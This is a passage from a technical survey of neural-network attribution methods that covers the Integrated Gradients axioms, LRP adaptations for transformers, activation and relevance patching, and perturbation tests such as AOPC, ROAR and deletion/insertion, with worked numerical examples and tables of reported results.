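3. Add up the maps, each multiplied by its weight, and set negative totals to zero.
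4. Enlarge the resulting grid to the size of the image.

This method resembles gradient × input applied to a hidden layer. It assumes that a cell's position in the grid matches a position in the image, and that one average weight is enough for a whole map. The heatmap is coarse, and its scores don't add up to the output.

### Two axioms and a pair of networks

Sundararajan and colleagues doubted that experiments could show which attribution methods were better, because no test they considered could separate the method's errors from the network's errors and the side effects of altering the data. They therefore looked for properties that any good method should have, and two of these have shaped the later debate.

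Completeness requires the scores to add up to f(x) − f(x′). If the input and the baseline differ in one feature and the outputs differ, that feature must receive a nonzero score. Gradient × input fails this requirement under saturation. Implementation invariance requires two networks that give the same output for every input to receive the same attributions. Gradients satisfy it because a derivative depends only on the function, not on how the network computes it.

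Their counterexample against LRP and DeepLIFT uses two small networks:

f = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))
g = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

The networks differ only in the position of the bias of −1, and they compute the same function. If x₁ is at least 1, the sums inside the outer ReLU are equal. If x₁ is below 1, neither sum is positive, so both networks output 0. At x₁ = 3, x₂ = 1, both output 1. The table gives the scores of x₁ and x₂ at that input, with a zero baseline for the methods that need one.

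| Method | Scores for f | Scores for g | Total for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 1.5, −0.5 | 1.5, −0.5 | 1 |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale rule | 1.5, −0.5 | 2, −1 | 1 |
| LRP, ε = 0, biases left out of denominators | 1.5, −0.5 | 2, −1 | 1 |
| LRP, ε = 0, biases in denominators | 3, −1 | 3, −1 | 2 |
| Gradient × input | 3, −1 | 3, −1 | 2 |

If the denominators leave out the biases, LRP divides the output of f in the ratio 3 to −1. In g, the bias has already reduced the first hidden neuron's value by 1, so the ratio is 2 to −1, and this version of LRP fails implementation invariance. If the denominators include the biases, LRP becomes gradient × input, which gives both networks the same scores but fails completeness. The basic rule therefore satisfies either completeness or implementation invariance here, depending on how it treats the biases, which many descriptions of LRP mention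 only in passing. DeepLIFT also fails the invariance test, although Sarpong and Commey list its Rescale rule as implementation-invariant in one of their tables.

Whether invariance is worth having depends on what the heatmap is for. Sundararajan and colleagues argue that training can end at either of two equivalent networks by chance, and that the credit given to each input should not depend on which one it reaches. An engineer who wants to know how one particular network reached its output may want the heatmap to reflect that difference, since f and g arrive at 1 by different steps. The same issue arises with attention weights in transformers, because different weights can lead to the same prediction.

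### Baselines and paths are choices too

Integrated Gradients satisfies both axioms, completeness and invariance, but so does integrating the gradients along any other smooth path from the baseline to the input. In min(1, a + b), a path that raises a before b gives all the credit to a, and the reverse order gives it all to b. Sundararajan and colleagues favour the straight line because it gives the same score to interchangeable features that have the same values in the input and in the baseline. A curved path also does this if such features move together along it, contrary to their claim that no other single path always does.

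Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that averages over several paths can also do this, and Shapley values are such an average. For min(x₁, x₂) at x₁ = 1, x₂ = 3 with a zero baseline, Integrated Gradients gives the whole output to x₁ because x₁ is the smaller value all along the straight line from the baseline to the input, while Shapley values give each feature half. Sundararajan and colleagues say that preferring one answer to the other is somewhat subjective.

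They also cited a theorem from the economics of cost sharing to argue that only path methods satisfy a certain set of axioms. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report that counterexamples to the 2017 uniqueness claims have since been published. They offer four new sets of axioms, each of which singles out Integrated Gradients within a particular class of methods. Users who accept one of these sets have a stronger reason to choose the straight-line path. A separate impossibility theorem shows that even methods that are complete and linear can fail to reveal how a model behaves.

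The choice of baseline remains open, because different baselines can give different attributions that are each correct for their own comparison. Sarpong and Commey illustrate this with f = x₁x₂ at (1, 1). From a baseline of (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives each feature 0.5. From (1, 0), it gives 0 to x₁ and 1 to x₂, because only x₂ changes between the baseline and the input.

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that has a score near zero and contains no signal. For images they use black, though they say random noise would also qualify. A black baseline gives zero to every black pixel, so a heatmap of a white "3" on black cannot mark the gap that distinguishes it from an "8". For text they use an all-zero embedding, which is not a valid input. A network trained on ordinary photographs may also have arbitrary gradients at the nearly black images along the path.

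Integrated Gradients can therefore be criticized as arbitrary, just as LRP can. Still, its baseline and path can be reported in one sentence, whereas LRP users have to report a rule for every layer and how they treated biases.

| Method | Quantity explained | Reference point | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity analysis | Response of the output to tiny changes | None | Behaviour very close to the input shows what matters |
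| Gradient × input | Output f(x), exactly only in special cases such as bias-free ReLU networks | Zero, implicitly | The slope at the input holds all the way to zero |
| LRP | Output f(x) | Zero activation, implicitly | The layers and the chosen rules reflect how the output arose |
| Integrated Gradients | Difference f(x) − f(x′) | Chosen baseline | The baseline means "nothing present", and the straight path is appropriate |
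| DeepLIFT | Difference f(x) − f(x′) | Chosen reference input | Each neuron's change can stand in for its slope |
| Occlusion | Change in the output when a feature or patch is removed | Replacement value | The network treats the replacement as absence |
| Shapley values | Difference between the outputs with all features and with none | Set by the value function | The value function describes absence correctly, and all orders count equally |
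| Grad-CAM | Positive evidence for a class in the last convolutional layer | Zero activation, implicitly | Grid positions match image positions, and one weight per map is enough |
| Deconvolution and guided backpropagation | No defined quantity | None | Negative backward signals can be discarded |

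## What changes when the model is a transformer?

LRP's rules divide relevance among the terms of a weighted sum, in which the activations vary with the input and the weights stay fixed. A transformer, the type of network behind today's language models and many image classifiers, also multiplies activations by other activations. Because neither factor is fixed, LRP's rules do not specify how to divide the product's relevance between them.

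### Attention and LayerNorm

A transformer processes a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words or patches of an image), each represented by a vector. In an attention layer, the network computes three new vectors from each token's vector, called the query, the key and the value. It takes the dot product of one token's query with every token's key, and a softmax turns the results into attention weights that add up to 1. The output for that token is the average of all the values, weighted by attention. If the rows of Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values, and d is the length of a key, then

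A = softmax(QKᵀ / √d)
O = AV

The layer therefore multiplies activations together in two places, queries by keys and attention weights by values. Gradient × input counts such products twice. For f = xy at x = 2, y = 3, the derivatives are 3 and 2, so x and y each score 6. The scores total 12, although the output is 6.

Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, worked out what gradient × input does to the total in each part of a transformer. In an attention layer, the total changes if the query-key scores correlate with the vectors they select, which is likely because the network computes both from the same tokens. The loss is worse in LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean from a set of activations and divides by their standard deviation. LayerNorm turns (3, 1) into (1, −1), and it turns (6, 2) into (1, −1) as well. Since scaling the input up or down leaves the output unchanged,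 the slope in that direction is zero, and the gradient × input scores sum to zero. (A small constant in the denominator leaves a tiny remainder.)

Attention weights can be used as a heatmap, but they leave out the value vectors and are the same whichever class the user asks about. Ali and colleagues found that heatmaps made from attention weights alone did worse on eight of nine data sets than gradient × input, which is itself flawed.

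### Holding the attention weights fixed

Ali and colleagues treat the attention weights and LayerNorm's divisor as constants during the backward pass. An attention layer then becomes a weighted sum of values, to which the ordinary LRP rule applies, so all the relevance goes to the values and none to the queries and keys. A programmer only needs to block the gradient through the attention weights and the divisor, then compute gradient × input. Later papers call the method CP-LRP, for conservative propagation.

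To test the method, Ali and colleagues started from a blank input, restored tokens in order of relevance, and averaged the probability of the correct class along the way. The table shows the results for two collections of film reviews.

| Quantities held constant | SST-2 | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| None (gradient × input) | 0.847 | 0.920 |
| Attention weights | 0.855 | 0.911 |
| LayerNorm's divisor | 0.907 | 0.935 |
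| Both | 0.908 | 0.939 |

Most of the improvement comes from how the method handles LayerNorm. Fixing the attention weights is the more controversial half of the method, and these results are weak evidence for it. On its own, it helped slightly on SST-2 and hurt slightly on IMDB.

*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) points out that early transformer versions of LRP applied its rules only inside the attention blocks and used ordinary gradients everywhere else, including for the activation functions. The two treatments differ for smooth activation functions, so two programs described as LRP can produce different heatmaps.

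### Splitting relevance between the factors

CP-LRP cannot show why the network attended to one token and not another. Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, therefore pass relevance through the attention weights too. At each product, they give half the relevance to each factor. At the softmax, they use a first-order Taylor expansion around the actual input. If zᵢ is a query-key score, aᵢ the resulting attention weight and R its relevance, then

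R(zᵢ) = zᵢ · (R(aᵢ) − aᵢ · Σⱼ R(aⱼ))

Suppose a token attends to two others, whose values are 4 and 0. The query-key scores are 1.1 and 0, which the softmax turns into weights of about 0.75 and 0.25, so the output is 3. CP-LRP gives all 3 units of relevance to the first value. AttnLRP gives 1.5 to that value and 1.5 to its attention weight. Of the weight's 1.5 units, the softmax rule passes 0.41 to the query-key score, and this is split equally between the query and the key. The other 1.09 units go to a bias term and never reach the input.

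Achtibat and colleagues defend this loss. A softmax over N zeros still outputs 1/N in every position, so part of its output does not come from its inputs. Ali and colleagues wanted strict conservation, but Achtibat and colleagues say that most attempts to enforce it at the softmax can make the scores numerically unstable.

Another weakness of the softmax rule is that the relevance of individual query-key scores depends on a constant that has no effect on the prediction. Adding 10 to both scores changes neither the attention weights nor the output, but it changes the relevance of the two scores from 0.41 and 0 to 4.16 and −3.75. The total is still 0.41. Adding the same function to every logit causes a similar problem.

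Achtibat and colleagues tested AttnLRP on several language models, including LLaMa 2 and Mixtral 8x7b, and on vision transformers. They report that it was more faithful than the alternatives they compared it with.

### The product of 2, 3 and 4

Halving the relevance at each product also makes the scores depend on the order of multiplication. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows this for 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. If the network multiplies 2 by 3 first, the last step multiplies 6 by 4. The 6 and the 4 get 12 units of relevance each, and the 6 passes its 12 back to the 2 and the 3, which get 6 each. If the network multiplies 3 by 4 first, the 2 gets 12 and the 3 and the 4 get 6 each. Leave-one-out scores do not depend on the order, because setting any factor to zero lowers the output by 24.

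| Method | Score of 2 | Score of 3 | Score of 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal splitting, (2 × 3) × 4 | 6 | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| Equal splitting, 2 × (3 × 4) | 12 | 6 | 6 | 24 |
| CP-LRP, with 2 × 3 as the attention weight | 0 | 0 | 24 | 24 |
| Leave-one-out | 24 | 24 | 24 | 72 |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | 8 | 8 | 8 | 24 |

Equal splitting therefore violates implementation invariance, since both orders compute the same function. To check whether this matters in a trained network, You and colleagues built two attention networks without a softmax, one computing (QKᵀ)V and the other Q(KᵀV), and gave them the same weights. Both classified handwritten digits, shrunk to 14 × 14 pixels, with 85% accuracy. The two networks' AttnLRP scores had a correlation of only 0.79, while leave-one-out and Integrated Gradients each gave identical scores for both.

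AttnLRP's scores were almost uncorrelated with the leave-one-out scores (0.07 for one network and −0.07 for the other). Integrated Gradients passed the invariance test but had a correlation of −0.37 with leave-one-out, so invariance alone evidently does not ensure that a method's scores match the effect of removing pixels.

An ordinary transformer applies a softmax between the two products, which prevents this regrouping. You et al. suggest that standard attention may have the same fault but do not demonstrate it.

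### Two yardsticks

You et al. also compared the methods on BERT, a 12-layer language model, after training for sentiment classification on SST and IMDB. They computed leave-one-out scores by masking single tokens, and ran insertion and deletion tests, which remove tokens in order of relevance. In the table, the removal gap is the result of removing the least relevant tokens first minus the result of removing the most relevant first, so a larger gap is better. Attention rollout multiplies the attention weights of successive layers together.

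| Method | Correlation with leave-one-out, SST | Correlation with leave-one-out, IMDB | Removal gap, SST | Removal gap, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.79 | 6.75 |
| Integrated Gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 | 0.12 | −0.72 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.35 | 1.47 |
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 3.14 |

You et al. conclude that AttnLRP does better on insertion and deletion, while CP-LRP comes closer to leave-one-out. The table supports this only for SST, where AttnLRP's lead in the removal gap is small. On IMDB, CP-LRP has the larger removal gap, and the two methods agree with leave-one-out about equally well.

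You et al. blame the softmax rule for AttnLRP's lower correlation on SST. If a token's query-key scores are all large but similar, attention is spread evenly and the local slopes are uninformative, even though removing one token could change a great deal. To locate the error, they skipped the rule in selected layers. On SST, skipping it in layers 7 to 12 raised the correlation from 0.22 to 0.55, while skipping it in layers 1 to 6 raised it only to 0.29. They conclude that the middle and later layers cause most of the error. But on IMDB, skipping the rule in the last two layers lowered the correlation from 0.25 to 0.20, and skipping it in the first seven raised it to 0.30.

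Neither leave-one-out nor removal tests can establish which method is more faithful. Leave-one-out can miss redundant words, as it missed both features in min(1, a + b). It also measures a different quantity from LRP. The two agree in a linear model, but for the product of 2, 3 and 4, leave-one-out gives each factor a score of 24, while LRP's scores are meant to sum to 24. Removal tests do account for several words disappearing together, but like leave-one-out, they give the model incomplete text that it may not handle normally.

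The measures used to judge heatmaps also give conflicting results. On IMDB, the leave-one-out scores had a removal gap of 3.14, less than half that of either LRP method. This is partly because the removal test removed blocks of 16 tokens, while leave-one-out scored tokens one at a time.

### Relevance that reaches the positions

Attention by itself ignores word order, so transformers add information about each token's position. In the simplest design, the network adds a position vector to the token's vector before the first layer. Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LRP*, argue that the heatmap should include the relevance that reaches this position information. For example, if one coordinate gets 3 from the word and 1 from its position, and its relevance is 8, the epsilon rule gives 6 to the word and 2 to the position. A heatmap that leaves out the 2 no longer adds up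 to the output. In three sizes of DeiT, a vision transformer, the positions received 16.75%, 22.39% and 9.22% of the relevance.

The arithmetic is correct, but it applies only to methods that drop the position's share of the relevance. Ali and colleagues stopped at the vector that combines word and position, so their total included that share, but a user could not tell how much of a word's score came from its position.

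Many language models instead use rotary encoding, which rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position. Bakish and colleagues treat the rotation as an input in every layer and give it half the relevance that reaches the rotated query and key. The equal-splitting rule fixes this share, whether or not word order affected the prediction.

Bakish and colleagues support their argument with a small model in which only position matters and existing rules give every token a score of zero. However, their example leaves out the softmax. Both tokens in the example have the same value, so if the attention weights added up to 1, the output would equal that value regardless of the tokens' positions.

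In tests like those of Ali and colleagues, on a LLaMa-2 model with 7 billion parameters, AttnLRP scored 0.779, the positional scores alone 0.771, and the two combined 0.796. The positional scores may do so well because they are largely a copy of the relevance of the queries and keys. On DeiT, the combined method did better than AttnLRP in all six comparisons that removed the least relevant patches first, but worse in three of the six that removed the most relevant first. The combined heatmaps keep only positive contributions, so in general they do not add up to the output either, despite the argument from conservation.

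### Rules for single operations

New architectures usually require new LRP code. Lee and Millan Arias (2025), in *Always Keep Your Promises*, avoid this with DynamicLRP, which has rules for 47 basic operations such as addition and matrix multiplication. Across 15 architectures, these rules covered 31,440 of 31,465 operations. The main technical obstacle was that gradient software does not store the inputs to an addition, since the gradient does not need them. DynamicLRP postpones LRP's division at such a step until it recovers the missing values from elsewhere in the network.

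This coverage means the program runs on many networks, but not that its rules are correct. For additions, Lee and Millan Arias propose splitting relevance among the terms in proportion to their absolute values, which Bach and colleagues had rejected because it hides evidence against a class. In a removal test on a vision transformer, DynamicLRP and AttnLRP both scored 1.46, with DynamicLRP set to skip the softmax, as CP-LRP does.

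### Scores for the parts of a network

Both families of methods can also score components inside a transformer. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) stops LRP's backward pass at a chosen layer to score that layer's attention heads, which are separate attention calculations that run side by side. Achtibat and colleagues used AttnLRP to find neurons that contributed to a language model completing "Ice bears live in the" with "Arctic". They changed the answer to "Desert" or "Candy Store" by switching off the corresponding neuron and activating others.

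Activation patching is the usual way to measure a component's effect. A researcher runs the model on two prompts, replaces one activation in the first run with its value from the second, and records how much the output changes. This takes a new forward pass for each component on each prompt (*Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, 2025), so testing 10,000 components on 100 prompts takes a million passes.

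Attribution patching estimates the same effects from gradients. If an activation is c in the first run and c* in the second, the estimated change in the output f is

(c* − c) · ∂f/∂c

*Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) reports that two forward passes and one backward pass give the estimates for every component at once. The formula assumes that the slope at c holds all the way to c*, so saturation can make the estimated change too large or too small. For f = min(1, c), the formula gives an increase of 2 when c moves from 0 to 2, although the output rises by only 1. When c moves from 2 to 0, it gives no change, although the output falls by 1.

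*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) compared these estimates with activation patching for the connections between components. The estimates accounted for only 27% of the variance in the measured effects and were on average about twice as large as those effects. For one connection with an especially large error, the output changed quickly at first and then levelled off, as in the first half of the example above. A later variant averages the gradients along the path between the two runs, in the same way as Integrated Gradients.

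*RelP* (2025) introduces relevance patching, which replaces the gradient in attribution patching with a coefficient from LRP's backward pass. In a ReLU network without biases, the coefficient from LRP's basic rule equals the gradient, so the two methods would give the same estimates. They differ in transformers because LRP handles components such as LayerNorm differently from the ordinary gradient.

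*RelP* tested both methods on 100 prompts in which the model has to supply the right name, such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". The eight models were three sizes of GPT-2, two of Pythia, two of Qwen2, and Gemma2-2B, and the largest had 7 billion parameters. For each model, the paper measured how well each method's estimates correlated with the results of activation patching. Relevance patching's estimates correlated more strongly, particularly for the outputs of the feed-forward blocks and for the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. This is good evidence that LRP's coefficients predict the effect of replacing one activation. But activation patching, like leave-one-out, can miss redundant components, because replacing only one of two may change nothing.

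### A steering test on sparse-autoencoder features

A single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, in the hope that each feature has one meaning. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested whether attribution scores identify the features that affect the model. SHAP is a widely used way of computing Shapley values. Their experiment had four steps:

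1. Pass film reviews through GPT-2 Small and convert its layer-7 activations into 32,768 features.
2. Train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict a review's sentiment from these features.
3. Score each feature's part in the probe's predictions with SHAP, Integrated Gradients and gradient × input, and average the scores over 2,000 reviews.
4. Increase one feature at a time inside GPT-2 and record how its preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word changes.

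The table gives rank correlations between the scores and the measured effects for 116 features. The importance correlation uses their absolute values, and the direction correlation uses their signed values. On a linear probe, all three attribution methods give identical scores.

| Probe | Score | Importance | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | SHAP, Integrated Gradients and gradient × input | 0.26 | −0.05 |
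| Linear | The probe's own weights | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| Neural network | SHAP | 0.28 | −0.16 |
| Neural network | Integrated Gradients | 0.28 | −0.05 |

Xie and Al-Moubayed call the agreement on importance moderate. It was statistically significant for SHAP and Integrated Gradients on both probes, but a correlation of 0.28 explains only about 8% of the variance in ranks. No attribution method showed significant agreement on direction. The three methods agreed much more closely with one another on the neural-network probe (correlations of 0.42 to 0.80), so agreement between methods is poor evidence that they are right about the model.

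The scores failed to predict direction partly because they were averaged. On the linear probe, a feature's average score is its weight times the difference between its mean activation in the scored reviews and in a background sample of 100 reviews. Both samples come from the same collection, so the sign of that difference is largely due to chance. The weight doesn't depend on the difference, which would explain why the probe's weights predicted direction much better. The scores also explain the probe, while the effects are measured in GPT-2, which may use a feature differently.

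Xie and Al-Moubayed scored 100 reviews individually and switched off features that were active in each. SHAP's correlation with the direction of the effect was weak, at 0.14 for the linear probe and 0.09 for the neural network.

They also edited sentences to change their sentiment and checked whether the features with high scores were the ones whose activation had changed. When they added a positive or negative clause to a neutral sentence, SHAP ranked a changed feature above an unchanged one 79% of the time, where chance is 50%. When they deleted a sentence's only sentiment word, the figure was 52%. They suspect that a deletion spreads small changes over many features, each too small to detect.

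## Does removing the highlighted pixels show that a heatmap is right?

Xie and Al-Moubayed tested attribution scores by changing features inside a language model and recording the effect on its output. The most common test of a heatmap changes the input instead. A researcher removes the pixels or words with the highest scores, then the next highest, and records how quickly the output falls. If the network relied on the highlighted features, removing them should damage the prediction more than removing others. This perturbation test doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of how a heatmap looks, so it meets Jacovi and Goldberg's condition for a test of faithfulness. However, removed pixels have to be replaced with something, and the network responds to the replacement as well as to the loss.

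### The area over the perturbation curve

Bach and colleagues tested LRP on binary images by flipping single pixels. In their 2015 comparison, Samek and colleagues extended the procedure to colour photographs and called it region perturbation:

1. Rank the regions of an image by their heatmap scores.
2. Replace the pixels of the top region with random values and record the class score.
3. Replace the next region as well, and continue for L steps.
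4. Average the drop in the class score over all steps, including step 0, and then over all images.

For one image, with x⁽ᵏ⁾ standing for the image after k replacements, the result is

AOPC = (1/(L + 1)) · Σₖ [f(x⁽⁰⁾) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾)], for k = 0 to L

The area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) is the average drop in score, counting the starting point as a drop of 0. Suppose the score starts at 10 and falls to 6, 5 and 4 as three regions are removed in the heatmap's order. The drops are 0, 4, 5 and 6, so the AOPC is 15/4 = 3.75. Removing regions in a random order might give scores of 10, 9, 8 and 6, with drops of 0, 1, 2 and 4 and an AOPC of 1.75. Both orders lower the score, so the useful figure is the difference between the two AOPCs. Early drops count most because a loss at the first step is included in the drop at every later step.

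AOPC depends only on the order of the regions. In the earlier two-layer example, the LRP rules gave b between none and 40% of the output, but every rule ranked a first, and so did the derivatives. The test would give all of them the same result, so it can't check whether a feature supplied the share of the output that a relevance method assigns to it.

AOPC also depends on the network, so a difference in AOPC between two networks doesn't show which one has the better heatmaps. Samek and colleagues tracked AOPC while a network was learning to classify CIFAR-10 images and found that it correlated with the network's performance. They suggested that AOPC might help to judge a network without labelled data.

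### The results of 2015 and 2017

Samek and colleagues tested two classifiers that other researchers had trained. They used 5,040 photographs each from MIT Places and SUN397 for the scene classifier, and 5,040 from ImageNet for the object classifier. In each image, they replaced the first 100 regions, each a 9 × 9 pixel patch, with uniform random noise. Together these regions covered 15.7% of the image. They chose noise because they considered a region highly relevant only if replacing it in arbitrary ways lowered the score. They repeated the process ten times to reduce the effect of chance.

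LRP had the largest AOPC on all three collections, with the epsilon rule slightly ahead of the alpha-beta rule. Deconvolution came second and clearly beat a random order. Sensitivity analysis came last, and on SUN397 it did worse than the random order. Samek and colleagues attribute that result to off-manifold inputs. The advantage over random order was much larger on ImageNet than on the two scene collections. They argue that cluttered scenes contain evidence almost everywhere, so removing even a random patch is likely to remove some of it.

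All five authors had co-written the paper that introduced LRP, so they were testing their own method, but they kept the LRP settings from that paper instead of tuning them for the test.

In 2017, Samek and colleagues reported the same kind of comparison for GoogLeNet on 5,040 ImageNet photographs, and the score again fell much faster when they used LRP to choose the patches. They also tested a network that sorted 4,154 newsgroup posts by topic. They deleted words by setting their input values to 0, and accuracy fell further with LRP than with sensitivity analysis.

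These results are now mainly of historical interest, since the networks date from the first half of the 2010s. Newer tests are consistent with parts of the ranking. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) compared nine methods on four ImageNet classifiers, and the plain gradient had the lowest average score. *Attribution-Based Diagnostics for Single-Cell Foundation Models* (Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues, 2026) found that LRP did best on three models of gene activity. The first study left out LRP and the second left out the plain gradient, so neither repeats the direct comparison between LRP and sensitivity analysis.

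### Does the test favour LRP?

Samek and colleagues say that the test does not artificially favour LRP. It assumes that a good heatmap ranks pixels by their relevance to the classification, which they regard as independent of conservation. AOPC indeed never checks whether scores add up, but a test can still favour a method if it measures something close to what the method computes.

A derivative describes the effect of a tiny change, but replacing a patch with noise is a large one. The effect of a replacement also depends on the new values and on which patches have already been replaced, so it isn't a share of the output. In a linear model, replacing a feature lowers the output by its weight times the difference between its old and new values. If the new value is zero, this drop equals the feature's contribution.

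The table shows the AOPC for the linear model f = 3a + b − 2c at a = 0, b = 4, c = 1, with two replacement values.

| Order of removal | Replace with 0 | Replace with 2 |
|---|---|---|
| By contribution (b, a, c) | 2.5 | −1 |
| By squared derivative (a, c, b) | 0 | −3 |
| Random order, on average | 1 | −1 |

With zeros as the replacement values, the order based on contributions performs best by a wide margin, and sensitivity analysis does worse than chance. A linear model has the same slopes everywhere, so a below-chance result can occur even without poorly trained slopes. This does not explain why sensitivity analysis did better on MIT Places than on SUN397 with the same classifier. With twos as the replacement values, the order based on contributions does no better than a random order, although the model and heatmap are unchanged.

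In a linear model, feeding in random noise has the same effect, on average, as feeding in the noise's mean. Image classifiers often subtract the average colour from their inputs, which puts zero near the middle of the range, so uniform noise may average close to zero. The 2017 newsgroup test matches the first column more directly, because it replaced words with zeros and LRP assigns no contribution to a zero input.

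LRP also had an advantage because its scores have signs, while those used for sensitivity analysis and deconvolution did not. Without signs, a region with strong evidence against the class can rank near the top, and removing it raises the class score. This is why c comes before b in the linear example. LRP ranks such a region at the bottom. This helps a user who wants to know what supports the prediction, but it has little to do with conservation.

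Samek and colleagues also attribute LRP's success to its explanations being global, whereas a derivative gives local information. Yet one of the LRP settings they tested was the epsilon rule with ε = 0.01. On a ReLU network, this rule is close to gradient × input, apart from how it treats biases. The sign and the multiplication by the pixel's value may therefore account for much of LRP's lead. Samek and colleagues accept that sensitivity analysis addresses a slightly different problem, and this is the best way to understand its low AOPC.

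### Retraining after removal

Replacing a hundred squares of a photograph with noise makes it an off-manifold input, with edges and colours that may never have appeared in the training images. The score can fall because of these changes even if no evidence for the class was removed. Comparing each heatmap with a random removal order corrects only for the part of this effect that doesn't depend on where the patches fall. If noise on a smooth sky lowers the score more than noise on gravel, a heatmap that highlights the sky will do well even if the sky was never evidence for the class.

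*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2019) proposed a solution called ROAR (remove and retrain). ROAR replaces the highest-scoring pixels in every training and test image with the average colour, then trains a new network on the altered images. Because the new network has learned from images with replaced pixels, a fall in its accuracy suggests that the replacement removed useful information. By this measure, several popular methods, including the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients, did no better than a random choice of pixels. Shah and colleagues later used a variant, DiffROAR, to test input gradients.

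As with DiffROAR, ROAR's result depends on what a new network can learn from the data as well as what the original one used. Suppose two features *a* and *b* always have the same value, and the trained network computes *f* = *a*. The correct heatmap assigns all the relevance to *a*. When a researcher removes *a* and retrains, the new network learns to use *b*, and accuracy does not fall. The correct heatmap would therefore fail ROAR. A heatmap that marked both features would do better, even though the original network did not use *b*.

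The opposite error is also possible. If a heatmap covers the outline of every rooster, removing those pixels leaves a grey shape that still looks like a rooster, and the new network can learn to recognise it. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) analysed this problem in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*. Their alternative, ROAD (remove and debias), fills each removed pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise, which makes the shape of the removed area hard to see. It tests the original network without retraining, which avoids most of the computation.

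ROAD comes closer to testing what this particular network uses, but replacing pixels with an average of their neighbours can restore much of the information removed. If a heatmap marks isolated pixels, their intact neighbours largely predict their values, so the test removes very little. If the heatmap marks one large area, the test fills it with a smooth blur. The test can therefore remove different amounts of information for two heatmaps that mark the same number of pixels.

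### How the replacement changes the ranking

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2020) found that results changed when they replaced the removed pixels with random values instead of the mean. They also found that the ranking of methods varied from image to image. Sarpong and Commey report that evaluations on the same benchmarks reach incompatible conclusions about which method is most faithful.

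Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024) examined 40 ways of removing pixels in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*. They found that rankings of heatmap methods contradicted each other because tests differed in what replaced the removed pixels and in whether the most or least relevant pixels were removed first. To fix this, they ran the test in both orders and took the difference between the two curves, which gave consistent rankings across the 40 replacements. If unnatural patches affect the network about equally in either order, the subtraction cancels their effect.

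The subtraction doesn't cancel a mismatch between the replacement and the state that a heatmap treats as "nothing present". In the linear example, replacing features with zeros gives an AOPC of 2.5 for the order based on contributions and −0.5 for its reverse, a difference of 3. Replacing them with twos gives both orders an AOPC of −1, so the difference is 0. No feature value in this example is off-manifold, so the subtraction has no off-manifold damage to remove.

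Møller and colleagues tested three heatmap methods on ConvNeXt, an image classifier, using three replacements for the removed pixels. RISE is an occlusion method that averages random masks, and Ra-NEM is their own method. The scores combine the two curves described in the next part, and higher scores are better.

| Replacement | Ra-NEM | RISE | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 0.466 | 0.267 | 0.191 |
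| Noise | 0.429 | 0.266 | 0.138 |
| Blur | 0.261 | 0.198 | 0.160 |

The order stays the same, but the gap between Ra-NEM and RISE shrinks from 0.199 when pixels are replaced with zeros to 0.063 with blur. Møller and colleagues conclude that the ranking appears stable. The evidence for this is weak, because they compared only three methods on one network and had trained Ra-NEM on all three replacements.

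### Deletion and insertion in two studies from 2026

Most recent studies use a pair of tests that Petsiuk, Das and Saenko introduced with RISE in 2018. Deletion tests whether the model can still make its prediction without the highlighted pixels. It replaces pixels from the highest score down and averages the probability of the class along the way. This average is the mean height of the perturbation curve, so lower is better. In the example with scores of 10, 6, 5 and 4, the mean is 6.25, which is the starting score minus the AOPC. Insertion tests whether the highlighted pixels are enough to produce the prediction. It starts from a blank or blurred image and restores the highest-scoring pixels first, so higher is better.

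Two studies that share two authors each applied both tests to 200 images, using small networks of about 300,000 parameters. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (Ahmed and Syfullah, 2026) classified photographs of hand signs. *AgroVisNet* (Mandal, Ahmed and Syfullah, 2026) classified diseases of radish, potato and pointed gourd. Both studies compared the pixel rankings from Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++, a variant with more compact heatmaps, with a random order.

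| Study | Order of pixels | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand signs | Random | 0.211 | 0.605 |
| Hand signs | Grad-CAM++ | 0.110 | 0.774 |
| Hand signs | Grad-CAM | 0.081 | 0.888 |
| Crop disease | Random | 0.225 | 0.902 |
| Crop disease | The two Grad-CAM methods | 0.340 to 0.356 | 0.925 to 0.932 |

For the hand signs, Ahmed and Syfullah take the deletion and insertion results as confirmation that the network relies on the highlighted region. For the crops, both methods did worse than the random order on deletion. Mandal and colleagues explain that a leaf fills most of the frame, so cutting out one compact area leaves plenty of diseased tissue elsewhere. They conclude that deletion is less informative for such images, and prefer insertion and average confidence drop.

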